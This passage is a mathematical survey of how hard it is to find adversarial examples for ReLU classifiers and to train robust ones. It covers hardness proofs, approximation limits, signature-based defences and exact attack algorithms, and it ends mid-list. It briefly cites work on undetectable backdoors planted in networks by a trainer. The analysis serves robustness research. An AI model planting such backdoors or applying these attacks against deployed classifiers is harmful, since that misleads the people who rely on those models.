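NP-hardness doesn't apply to a single fixed network. In MNIST, a standard data set of handwritten digits, each greyscale image has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits in total. For any one classifier of such images, there is a table that lists the nearest adversarial example for each of the 2⁶²⁷² possible images. Looking up an entry takes one pass over the image's bits, so the table is a fast and exact attack on this network. But it has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries, so nobody could compute or store it. The example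 shows only that the theorem doesn't determine whether a particular network is hard to attack. P ≠ NP doesn't rule out a better attack that exploits some regularity in that network's weights.

We also can't infer much about trained networks in general from the theorem. The networks in the proof encode logic circuits, and Marro and Lombardi chose them without regard to how likely training is to produce similar ones. Trained networks could be mostly easy or mostly hard to attack exactly; either would be consistent with the proof.

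The 3SAT instances that arise in practice can be much easier than the worst ones. SAT solvers, programs that look for satisfying assignments, routinely solve large formulas from industry. Hemaspaandra and Williams recount that engineers used them to validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. Yet the same solvers need exponential time on random formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. Unlike random formulas, industrial ones come from a small and highly structured part of the space of all formulas.

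Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest that these formulas are easy because they are repetitive. A circuit design reuses the same modules, and an airline schedule applies the same rules to hundreds of routes, so a short program could generate the whole formula. But this compressibility can't be the full explanation. If we could decide the satisfiability of all highly compressible formulas in slightly more than polynomial time, then nondeterministic exponential time would equal deterministic exponential time, which is nearly as unexpected as P = NP. Some very regular formulas are also hard for solvers, such as those that express the pigeonhole principle (n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes without sharing). Trained networks have plenty of structure too, but nobody has shown that it makes finding attacks easier.

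### Random noise in the weights does not remove the hardness

Hardness proofs use networks with carefully chosen weights. The difficulty might depend on exact coincidences, such as weights that cancel perfectly, and vanish if every weight were slightly off. Trained networks might then be easier, since training involves a lot of randomness. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines this possibility with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the worst instance, random noise perturbs its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Spielman and Teng used smoothed analysis in 2004 to explain why the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice.

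Soltanalian's noise acts on every weight and every constant q of the network independently:

q → clip(round(q + σZ))

Here Z is a standard normal random variable and σ is the noise level. Rounding is to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᴮ, where B is the length in bits of the longest number in the instance, and clipping limits the result to the range from −2 to 2. The exact verification problem is to decide whether the network's output is at most a threshold τ for all inputs whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The permitted inputs and the threshold do not change.

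The theorem assumes that BPP does not contain all of NP, which is equivalent to NP ≠ RP because anyone can check a satisfying assignment. Under this assumption, no verifier that is always correct runs in expected time polynomial in the network size, the bit length and 1/σ for every base network. This holds even when σ is fixed at 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) and the networks have one hidden layer, at most three inputs per ReLU, and original weights between −1 and 1.

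The proof makes the difference between "yes" and "no" cases too large for the noise to close. It starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. For each clause, the network has three ReLUs that add ⅓ for each true literal, and a fourth that subtracts ⅓ for each true literal beyond the first. A satisfied clause contributes exactly ⅓ and a violated clause 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum, because rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The highest output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy.

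If a formula with 600 clauses is satisfiable, the highest output is 200. Otherwise, every assignment violates at least 60 clauses, and the highest output is at most 180. The threshold is 190, which leaves a margin of 10 on both sides. The noise perturbs up to 8,404 numbers. Soltanalian bounds how much each one can affect the output, and together these bounds limit the output's shift to at most about 5.4 on average, for any input. This limit is a sum of many independent contributions, so it is rarely far from its average. For a formula with m clauses, the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). The construction always uses at least 64 clauses, so the probability is below 0.04%.

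A fast verifier would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3SAT. The algorithm builds the network, adds the noise, runs the verifier, and stops it if it takes more than 100 times its expected running time. The timeout affects at most 1% of runs, and approximating the normal distribution on a computer adds at most another 1% to the error. The total error stays far below ⅓, which puts 3SAT in BPP.

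The large margin is essential. In the usual reductions, a formula may be unsatisfiable because of a single clause, and the margin stays constant while the number of noisy weights grows. Soltanalian compared the two cases numerically by combining up to 128 copies of a small network. As copies were added, the noise level at which the bound still guaranteed the right answer half the time stayed near 0.0011 if every copy contained a contradiction, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 if only one did.

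The result also applies to attacks, because the permitted inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around (½, …, ½). At this midpoint, the output before the noise is −m/6, well below the threshold τ, so any permitted input with an output above τ is an adversarial example for it. The proof rules out some heuristic attacks as well as exact ones. The randomised algorithm for 3SAT would still work with a polynomial-time heuristic attack that succeeded on most of the attackable noisy copies of each base network. Under the same assumption, every polynomial-time attack therefore does badly on some base networks, even after averaging over the noise.

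This removes one possible reason for optimism, but the networks it covers are not much closer to trained ones. An adversary still chooses the base network, and with noise of 0.0005 on weights of up to 1, the result is still recognisably a logic circuit. Wurm describes the noise as preprocessing, applied once before the usual question about inputs, and reads the theorem as showing that worst-case hardness survives it. Soltanalian states that the theorem doesn't predict running times on networks trained from data, and that polynomial algorithms may exist for special architectures or for networks in which training has produced large margins. The theorem also doesn't cover much stronger noise. According to the technical report, language models were used substantially in exploring the proof and drafting the text, so independent checking would be welcome, although the central identities are short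 enough to verify by hand.

### Does the hardness protect a defender?

An attacker may still succeed against a network even if finding exact attacks is NP-hard, because the attacker doesn't have to solve every instance. Often a single misclassified image is enough, and the attacker can look for inputs on which the search is easy. Security in cryptography requires a problem that is hard for almost every key, whereas NP-hardness only guarantees that hard instances exist.

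The defender's task may well be harder than the attacker's, because Marro and Lombardi showed that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ ask whether some y exists such that a quickly checkable condition holds for all z. Here y is a choice of weights, z is a perturbed input, and the condition is that z gets the same label as the original input. An attack only has to find one suitable input, so its problem has no "for all" part.

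The proof reuses the network from the reduction of 3SAT but stores some of the variables in the weights, as zeros and ones, and leaves the others to the input. The weights make the network robust exactly when no input satisfies the formula. Suppose p is stored in a weight and y comes from the input:

- With the clauses (p or y) and (p or not y), setting p to false makes the network robust, because either value of y violates one of the clauses.
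- With the clauses (p or y) and (not p or not y), no weight works. If p is false, the attack makes y true, and if p is true, the attack makes y false.

The problem restricts the weights because otherwise setting them all to zero would give a network that returns the same label everywhere and is perfectly robust. (The paper's printed definition has "implies" where the proof uses "and". Taken literally, it would count any forbidden choice of weights as a solution.) The problem is this hard even though it doesn't require the network to be accurate.

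Robust training is strictly harder than attacking if the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. If P = NP, the hierarchy collapses to P, and both tasks can be solved in polynomial time.

One objection is that this is a worst-case result about hand-built networks, while defenders train ordinary networks on ordinary data. Marro and Lombardi reply that a worst-case analysis needs no assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm. They add that similar gaps elsewhere tend to show up in practice. For example, formulas with "exists" followed by "for all" are much harder for existing solvers than plain SAT. They also argue that the two ingredients of the proof are realistic, since networks can learn functions as complicated as logical formulas, and robustness is by definition a claim about all nearby inputs. Finally, they cite many published defences that other researchers later broke, including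 defensive distillation and several detectors of adversarial examples.

The record of broken defences is consistent with the theorem, but also with other explanations, some of which Marro and Lombardi list. An attacker can query the finished model and adapt to it, while the defender has to guess what attacks will look like. The attacker can also concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many. And a defence must not reduce accuracy too much. Any of these could produce the same record even if robust training were computationally easy. The comparison with solvers is better evidence, but it is still an analogy.

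The order of difficulty can also be reversed, so that attacking is harder than defending. Marro and Lombardi propose a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on every incoming input and flags the input if it finds an adversarial example within ε. This catches every adversarial example made with a budget of up to ε, because the original input lies within ε of it and has a different label. An attacker with a larger budget has to find an input that has the wrong label and is itself robust. This is another "exists … for all" problem, and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard.

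Counter-Attack runs an exact attack on every query. A heuristic attack takes less computation and never flags an input without reason, but it may let adversarial examples through. Counter-Attack also flags genuine inputs that lie close to the decision boundary, so on a fragile network it would flag almost every input. The worst-case guarantee is again weak. Marro and Lombardi expect the defence to be easy to fool when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

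### Cryptographic hardness by design

Real protection would require attacks to fail on almost all inputs. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) shows how to build a classification task with this property using digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Nobody without the secret key can sign a new message in polynomial time, except with negligible probability.

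Any classifier that is usually right but has adversarial examples, with changes measured by the number of altered bits, can be adapted to a new task in which every input comes with a signature and a public key. The new classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and otherwise answers as the old one would. An attacker who alters the input has to forge a signature for the altered version. A polynomial-time attacker can't do this, so the attack succeeds barely more often than the classifier errs without an attack. An attacker with unlimited time can try all possible signatures, and because the signatures are short, replacing one adds little to the size of the change.

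An attacker could still replace the public key with one whose secret key they know. Garg and colleagues therefore store the public key in an error-correcting code, so that a slightly altered version still decodes to the original key. As a result, polynomial-time attackers fail even if they can alter a constant fraction of an n-bit key encoding. Attackers with unlimited computing power can succeed by changing a number of bits that grows only like a power of log n. The construction assumes that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

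Some systems, such as a car that has to react to a road sign, can't reject an input. For these systems, Garg and colleagues give a different task, in which the label records whether the input's signature is valid. Each input contains n copies of its signature, and the classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which exceeds the attack budget, and can turn a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. Polynomial-time attackers almost never succeed, but an attacker with unlimited time fools the classifier on half of all inputs, making it no more accurate than guessing.

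A converse also holds. Suppose the data can be sampled efficiently, and attackers with unlimited time succeed noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers. Then we can efficiently generate formulas that are almost certainly satisfiable, but for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds a satisfying assignment with more than negligible probability. To prove this, we draw training data, train the classifier, draw a test input, and write a formula stating that a nearby input gets a wrong label, so that solving the formula means finding an attack. Combining many such formulas turns a modest gap between the two kinds of attacker into near-certain failure for the polynomial-time attacker. So a defender who wants to rely on the attacker's limited computing time needs NP to be hard on average, which nobody has derived from P ≠ NP.

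Garg and colleagues ask whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of protection, and the question is open. Photographs don't come with signatures. A camera could sign its images to protect against later changes to the file, but the camera would also sign a photograph of a road sign with a misleading sticker on it.

Attackers can also use cryptography. Wurm cites Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network for a client can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect. The worst-case hardness of backdoor detection would not guarantee this, because a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem may still have easy instances, as Wurm notes.

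## Can the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation at least be approximated?

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack on unrestricted ReLU networks can guarantee to approximate the decision boundary distance to within any finite factor. Such a guarantee would be valuable, since knowing the distance to within a factor of two is often enough to judge a model. Many other NP-hard problems do have fast algorithms that guarantee an answer close to the best one. One example is MAX-CUT, which asks how to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. If we place the nodes one at a time, always in the group that cuts more of the edges to nodes already placed, we cut at least half of all edges, and therefore at least half as many as the best split does.

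### Distance ratios, radius factors and guarantees on the objective

An approximate attack can come with a guarantee of one of these kinds:

- **Distance ratio α.** If the boundary distance is r₀, the attack returns an adversarial example at a distance of at most α·r₀. If no input has a different label, it reports this.
- **Radius factor γ.** Given a budget ε, the algorithm either finds an adversarial example within γε or proves that none exists within ε. If the nearest one lies between ε and γε, either answer is allowed.
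- **Guarantee on the objective.** The attack stays within the budget and returns a point at which the attack objective, such as the margin, is close to its maximum. "Close" can mean within a ratio or within an additive error.

If an attack has a distance ratio, its result also certifies a lower bound on the boundary distance. Suppose an attack with a distance ratio of 3 returns an adversarial example at distance 0.12. The boundary distance is then at least 0.12/3 = 0.04, so no adversarial example exists within a budget of 0.03. This bound doesn't rule out an adversarial example within a budget of 0.05, but the returned example lies within 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The same argument works for any budget, so the attack also has a radius factor of 3.

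The conversion also works in the other direction. We can run an algorithm with a radius factor of 3 on a series of budgets, each 1% larger than the last. At some point it proves robustness for one budget and finds an adversarial example for the next, so that example is at most 3.03 times as far away as the nearest one.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that the same arithmetic applies to methods that compute lower bounds. If such a method always returns at least r₀/α, multiplying its result by α gives an upper bound with the same ratio, though not an actual adversarial example. Approximating the distance from below is therefore just as hard as approximating it from above.

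The certificate is only valid if the ratio holds for every input. An attack that comes within 5% of the optimum on average may be off by a factor of ten on the input we care about. Without a guaranteed ratio, we can still bracket the distance for each input, using an attack for the upper bound and a separate method for the lower bound. If they return 0.12 and 0.05, the attack's example is at most 2.4 times as far away as the nearest one. On small networks, the lower bounds that Weng and colleagues computed were within a factor of two to three of the exact distance, and their algorithms were more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver. These measurements don't guarantee similar results on other networks.

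### The ℓ1 distance and the set-cover problem

Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 boundary distance of ReLU networks with n neurons to within a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a quantity that goes to zero as n grows. The theorem concerns only growing networks and gives no limit for any fixed size. Even if we applied the formula to a network of 10,000 neurons, where ln n is about 9.2, it would not rule out a guaranteed ratio of 10.

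The proof is a reduction from set cover. An instance consists of n elements and d sets that together contain all of them, and the task is to cover every element with as few sets as possible. Even approximating this minimum to within a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard, which was not fully proved until 2014.

The network has one input per set, and setting an input to 1 selects that set. The attack starts from (0, …, 0), where no set is selected, so the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation is the number of selected sets. If inputs could only be 0 or 1, one layer would be enough. Each element would get a ReLU that checks whether the inputs of the sets containing it add up to at least 1, and the output would be positive only if this held for every element.

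Real inputs break this simple version because they can select half a set. Take three elements and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Covering everything takes two sets, but the input (½, ½, ½) gives every element a total of 1 at an ℓ1 distance of only 1.5. Weng and colleagues therefore pass each input u through a gate first, with δ = 1/d:

t = −max(0, δ − u) + max(0, u − 1 + δ)

The gate returns a positive value only if u is above 1 − δ. An element's score is the largest t among the sets that contain it, and the network's output is the smallest of these scores. ReLUs can compute both the maximum and the minimum, since max(a, b) = a + max(b − a, 0). A positive output means the label has changed.

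In the example, δ is ⅓. At the starting point every gate returns −⅓, so the output is −⅓. At (½, ½, ½) every gate returns 0, so the output is 0, which isn't positive. At (1, 1, 0) the gates return ⅓, ⅓ and −⅓. Each element belongs to at least one of the first two sets, so all scores are ⅓ and the label changes.

The attack only has to raise the inputs above 1 − δ, not all the way to 1. If the smallest cover has k sets, the nearest adversarial examples lie just beyond an ℓ1 distance of k(1 − 1/d), which is 4/3 in the example. When there are many sets, 1 − 1/d is close to 1, so a good approximation of the distance would give an equally good approximation of the smallest cover.

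The reduction depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, selecting all the sets requires no larger a perturbation than selecting one, so the problem becomes trivial. Under the ℓ2 norm, the distance grows with the square root of the number of sets selected, and the reduction with the same network rules out only approximation ratios below about √(ln n), or 3.0 for n = 10,000.

There is also a slip in how the theorem counts neurons. In the proof for real inputs, n is the number of elements, but the network needs extra neurons for the gates and to compute maxima and minima. If it has n³ neurons, for example, the proof rules out a ratio of only a third of the logarithm of the neuron count. The theorem is still true as stated, because it follows from a stronger result.

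### Why no finite ratio is possible

The problem defined in Weng and colleagues' appendix allows any ReLU network with fixed weights and any starting input whose output isn't positive. The logarithmic limit on the ratio comes from the set-cover instances, not from this definition. In those instances, the sets together contain every element, so selecting all of them always gives a cover. The input (1, …, 1) is therefore always an adversarial example, and the distance is finite.

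For these particular networks, the logarithmic bound is tight. The greedy algorithm for set cover, which repeatedly chooses the set with the most uncovered elements, uses at most about ln n + 1 times as many sets as the optimum. An attacker who recognised such a network could read the sets off its weights, run the greedy algorithm, and get an adversarial example whose perturbation is within roughly the same factor of the smallest possible.

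The earlier construction from 3SAT doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists. The following argument is derived from that construction and is not a theorem in either paper. If the formula is satisfiable, the network has an adversarial example within ½ of the starting point. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network labels every input 0, so there is no adversarial example at any distance. An attack with a distance ratio of 2, 1,000 or 2ⁿ would have to return an adversarial example in the first case and couldn't return one in the second, so it would decide 3SAT. Allowing a radius factor doesn't help, for the same reason. With a budget of ½, the algorithm can't prove robustness if the formula is satisfiable and can't find an adversarial example if it isn't, so its answer would also decide 3SAT.

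The argument doesn't depend on fixed precision. Wurm's version of the network, which works for real inputs, also never reaches its threshold if the formula is unsatisfiable, no matter how large the perturbation is.

Knowing a distant adversarial example doesn't help to find a near one. This matters because the case above is arguably unrealistic. Any useful classifier gives different labels to different inputs, so an attacker can use an image from another class as a first adversarial example. In the 8-bit version of the construction, every pixel starts at 127 and means "true" if it is above that. If we make the network also return the label 1 whenever the first pixel is 255, setting that pixel to 255 gives a known adversarial example at an ℓ∞ distance of 128 steps.

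If the formula is satisfiable, there is another adversarial example one step away, with 128 for "true" and 127 for "false". (If every variable is false, we lower one pixel to 126 so that the image differs from the starting one.) If the formula is unsatisfiable, the nearest adversarial example is 128 steps away. A polynomial-time attack with a guaranteed ratio below 128 would distinguish the two cases and so solve 3SAT. A ratio of 128 is trivial, because every change from this starting image is between 1 and 128 steps. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee a better worst-case ratio than returning the example we already have.

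Like the original hardness proof, this argument doesn't apply to trained networks. But it does mean any proof of an approximation ratio must use some property of the classifier, as Awasthi and colleagues do for classifiers defined by quadratic polynomials.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial running times. An approximation algorithm that took 2^√n steps would be consistent with it and far faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. To exclude running times like this, complexity theorists have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that for some δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3SAT formula with n variables in time proportional to 2^(δn). Weng and colleagues showed that, under ETH, there is a constant c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm with a running time of 2^(o(n^c)) achieves their logarithmic ratio. If c were ½, for example, this would exclude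 a running time of 2^(n^0.4).

The 3SAT algorithms of 2026 that Brunner and colleagues describe refuted this hypothesis, though their speedup is substantial only for enormous formulas. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant factor, their exponent n log log n/√(log n) is about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. The corollary remains a valid implication, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives a lower bound on running time.

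A bound of the same type follows from the weaker assumption that 3SAT with n variables takes more than 2^(n^δ) steps for some δ > 0. The new algorithms are far too slow to contradict this assumption, because their exponent still grows faster than n^0.99. Since the 3SAT construction enlarges the problem only polynomially, the assumption implies that any attack with a finite distance ratio needs more than 2^(N^c) steps on some networks of description length N, where c > 0 is a constant that may be much smaller than δ.

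### Ratios on the attack objective

Instead of minimizing distance, an attack could maximize the margin within a fixed budget. Ignoring ties, an attack that guarantees even a loose approximation ratio for this margin also answers exactly whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. For example, if the largest margin is positive, an attack with a ratio of 1,000 must return a point with at least a thousandth of that margin. That point's margin is also positive, so it has a different label and is an adversarial example.

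*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. The underlying construction encodes the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour. Every node gets its own whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The output gains 1 for each input that equals the number of a node of its colour, and 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of two connected nodes' numbers. An input or sum that only comes close adds a fraction of 1.

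For example, let the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the green node 4 and the blue node 8, with edges between 1 and 4, 1 and 8, and 4 and 8. The input (1, 4, 8) scores three points for the nodes and three for the edges, the highest possible output. If we delete the edge between 4 and 8, the sum 12 no longer adds a point, and the highest possible output is 5.

So far, an attack could guarantee a ratio of 6/5 without distinguishing the two graphs. But the last layer of a network can add any constant. Subtracting 5 makes the maximum 1 for the first graph and 0 for the second, so an attack that guarantees any finite ratio would distinguish them. To turn this into an attack problem, we can start from (−1, −1, −1), where the output is −5, with an ℓ∞ budget of 9, and say that the label changes when the output becomes positive.

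The meaning of a ratio therefore depends on where zero is set. This matters for attacks that maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is always positive. With two labels, the label changes when the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. If the largest loss within the budget is 0.9, an attack with a ratio of 2 may return a point with a loss of 0.5 and miss the adversarial example. So a ratio on the loss guarantees less than a ratio on the margin.

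Efficient approximation is still impossible for unrestricted networks unless P equals NP. We can scale the scores of the 3SAT network so that the margin is 10 at satisfying assignments and −10 everywhere else. The largest loss is then about 10 if the formula is satisfiable and about 0.000045 if it isn't, so an efficient attack guaranteed to approximate the largest loss within any factor below 220,000 could decide 3SAT. Scaling the scores further rules out larger factors too.

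With few inputs and few layers, we can compute the maximum exactly. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that enumerates the regions on which the network is linear and solves a linear program on each. For d inputs and ℓ layers, including the output layer, of at most n neurons each, it takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial factor. Ignoring that factor, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons takes about a billion steps with three inputs and 10²³⁵² with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

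Limiting only one of the two quantities isn't enough. If a network can be arbitrarily deep, deciding whether its output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input variable. Froese and colleagues also argued that enumeration is essentially optimal, but that argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and now needs another basis. Their NP-hardness results don't depend on that hypothesis.

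### Additive error

An additive guarantee doesn't preserve signs, so the argument about ratios doesn't apply. If the largest margin is 0.1, an attack guaranteed to come within 0.2 of it can return a point with a margin of −0.1. The guarantee also depends on the scale of the outputs, since multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 multiplies every error by 1,000 without changing any label. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the outputs have a fixed range.

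In the unrestricted case with outputs between 0 and 1, the 3SAT construction again gives a network whose largest output is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise. Estimating the largest output with an error below ½ is therefore NP-hard, while always answering ½ guarantees an error of at most ½.

*Iterated Narrow Networks*, by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), extends this kind of result to networks that are only four neurons wide. They consider a network that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones and feed its output back in as the next input, as happens when a neural controller acts repeatedly on a system. The task is to estimate the lowest output that any permitted starting point can produce within T steps. Bournez and colleagues show that the difficulty of doing so with an additive error below ¼ depends on how the problem specifies T:

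| Limit on the number of steps | Estimating the lowest output within ¼ |
|---|---|
| T written in unary (a million steps take a million symbols) | NP-hard |
| T written in binary (a million steps take 20 bits) | NEXP-hard |
| no limit | undecidable |

NEXP, the exponential-time analogue of NP, is known to be larger than P, so in the binary case no polynomial-time algorithm exists even if P = NP. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm works at all. The unary case is the relevant one for ordinary classifiers, because we can unroll T repetitions into a single deep network of width four.

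The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One coordinate stores the part of the machine's tape to the left of its current position, as a number written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. Another stores the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state. The gap between 1 and 3 allows a continuous function to read the number's first digit. But a region of permitted starting points also contains numbers with other digits, which don't represent any tape, like the half-true variables in the earlier reductions. The fourth coordinate flags these numbers. It starts at 0, rises as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit, and never falls.

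The flag is enough for a yes-or-no question, where we can require it to be exactly 0. For an approximation, a nonzero flag has to be large enough to notice. The starting value 1/8 (0.02 in base 4) raises the flag to ½, but 0.2499, which just misses the range for the digit 1, initially raises it to only 0.0004. The result on additive error therefore needs a further gap construction to keep such near misses away from the outputs of accepting runs. The undecidability proof for the yes-or-no question has no near misses because it starts from a single valid tape.

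The unary result also holds for smooth activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and GELU. For these, the proof by Bournez and colleagues needs a width of six. They show that the estimate is NP-hard for some positive additive error, but they don't say how large that error is.

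## For which classifiers do attack algorithms have proven guarantees?

Polynomial-time attacks with proven guarantees exist for several restricted classes of classifiers. The attack is exact for some classes, such as single linear classifiers. For others it has a radius factor, so the adversarial example it finds may lie somewhat outside the budget. Other attacks work on any classifier but are guaranteed only for random inputs from certain distributions.

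### Small sets of linear classifiers

A defender can keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each input. A perturbation that fools one of them may fail on the others, so the attacker may have to randomise as well. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) treats this as a zero-sum game. The defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks a perturbation within the budget, and the attacker wins if the classifier gives the wrong label. An optimal attack is a probability distribution over perturbations that maximises the chance of fooling the classifier it fools least often.

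Suppose the input is the number 0, its true label is "plus", and the perturbation budget is 1. One classifier outputs "minus" above 0.5, and the other outputs "minus" below −0.5. An attacker who chooses between perturbations of +0.8 and −0.8 with equal probability fools each classifier half of the time. The attacker can't do better, because no single perturbation fools both.

For n linear classifiers with k labels each, there are kⁿ combinations of answers. The inputs that produce a given combination form a convex region with flat sides, and a convex program finds the point in that region nearest to the original input. By solving one program per combination, the attack can list every combination it can produce within the allowed perturbation size. This takes 8 programs for three classifiers with two labels each and 100,000 for five classifiers with ten labels each. If n is fixed, the total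 time is polynomial in the number of input coordinates.

Perdomo and Singer use the multiplicative weights method to turn this list into a near-optimal distribution over perturbations. All classifiers start with the same weight. In each round, the attack picks the reachable combination in which the classifiers that err have the greatest total weight, then lowers the weight of those classifiers. After a number of rounds proportional to (ln n)/δ², a random choice among the perturbations from all rounds comes within δ of the best possible success rate. For a fixed n, a linear program over the list would give the exact optimum. The list also gives an exact attack on a single classifier that takes a majority vote among a fixed number of linear classifiers.

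Perdomo and Singer prove that finding one perturbation that causes a given expected loss is NP-hard if the number of classifiers grows with the input dimension, even with two labels. The hard part is choosing which classifiers to fool. If some perturbation within the budget fools all of them, we can find it efficiently, because each classifier contributes one linear inequality and all the inequalities must hold at once.

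For this case, the attack runs gradient descent on a weighted sum with one term per classifier. Each term is zero if the classifier is fooled and otherwise equals its score for the correct label. After a number of steps proportional to ε²/δ², the sum is within δ of its minimum. A small sum doesn't always mean the attack succeeded, since a point just short of every decision boundary also has a small sum. We can fix this by requiring each classifier to err by a small margin, provided that a perturbation with such a margin exists.

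### ReLU networks with few inputs

Enumerating regions also gives an exact attack on ReLU networks. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues builds up the pieces on which the network is linear, one layer at a time:

1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer is active on one side of a hyperplane and inactive on the other. Together, these hyperplanes cut the input space into cells.
2. Within one cell we know which neurons are active, so the arguments of the second-layer neurons are linear functions of the input. Each of these neurons can cut the cell with another hyperplane.
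3. The algorithm repeats this up to the last hidden layer. It uses linear programs to discard pieces without an interior, which loses nothing because the network is continuous.
4. On each remaining piece, a linear program finds the largest margin within the budget.

To get the ℓ∞ boundary distance instead, we find, for each piece, the smallest budget that reaches the decision boundary. For example, the score 1 − |x₁ − x₂| has two pieces. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 1 − x₁ + x₂, and its minimum within a budget of ε around the point (0, 0) is 1 − 2ε, at (ε, −ε). This reaches zero at ε = ½. The other piece is the mirror image and gives the same value, so the boundary distance is ½.

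The number of pieces depends strongly on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer draws a line across a plane. A new line adds one piece, plus one more for each earlier line that it crosses, so twenty neurons give at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 pieces. In higher dimensions the maximum for twenty neurons grows as follows:

| Inputs | Largest number of linear pieces |
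|---|---|
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

With 20 or more inputs, all 2²⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons can occur. The running time for d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n neurons is n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N), where N is the length of the problem in bits. This is polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed, but it quickly becomes impractical as they grow. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the first factor is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

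The Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer supports the claim that enumeration is nearly optimal, but Froese and colleagues also prove that maximising a network's output is W[1]-hard with respect to d, even with one hidden layer. Few experts expect a W[1]-hard problem to have an algorithm that runs in f(d) · poly(N) time, where d may affect the factor f(d) but not the exponent of N. Such an algorithm does exist for deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two inputs to the same output, which takes (d + 1)^d steps times a fixed power of n. W[1]-hardness makes a similar running time unlikely for attacks, but it doesn't rule out one like n^√d.

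The relevant dimension is the number of quantities the attacker can vary, which may be much smaller than the number of inputs. Suppose an attacker can change only the brightness and contrast of an image, by adding one constant to all pixels and multiplying them by another. The network's output is then a function of these two constants, which a ReLU network with two inputs can compute. If the original network has a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, this function has at most 500,501 linear pieces, whether the image has 784 pixels or a million. An exact attack is therefore feasible, but it misses every adversarial example that requires other changes.

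### A constant radius factor for sums of absolute values

Consider a network with one hidden layer that computes a sum of absolute values, each of a linear function without a constant term:

S(z) = |a₁·z| + |a₂·z| + … + |aₘ·z|

The attack starts at the origin, and the label changes when S exceeds a threshold τ. Because S is convex, it reaches its maximum over the allowed perturbations at a corner of the box, where every coordinate is +ε or −ε. The largest value of S over all vectors of plus and minus ones is the ∞→1 norm of the matrix A with rows a₁ to aₘ, so the maximum over the box is ε times this norm. Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor.

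Since |t| is the larger of t and −t, we can write the norm as the maximum of the sum of all terms Aⱼᵢ yⱼ zᵢ, where every yⱼ and zᵢ is +1 or −1. The approximation replaces these signs with unit vectors and the products yⱼzᵢ with inner products. This gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem that we can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. Its optimum R is at least as large as the norm, because every choice of signs corresponds to a choice of unit vectors along a single line that gives the same sum.

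Grothendieck's inequality states that R exceeds the norm by at most a constant factor, however large the matrix is. Alon and Naor turned the inequality into an algorithm in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality* (2004). One way to round the vectors back to signs uses a proof by Krivine:

1. Replace the unit vectors vⱼ and uᵢ with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c⟨vⱼ, uᵢ⟩), where c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.881. This is the largest c for which the construction works.
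2. Choose a random hyperplane through the origin. Vectors on one side of it become +1, and vectors on the other side become −1.

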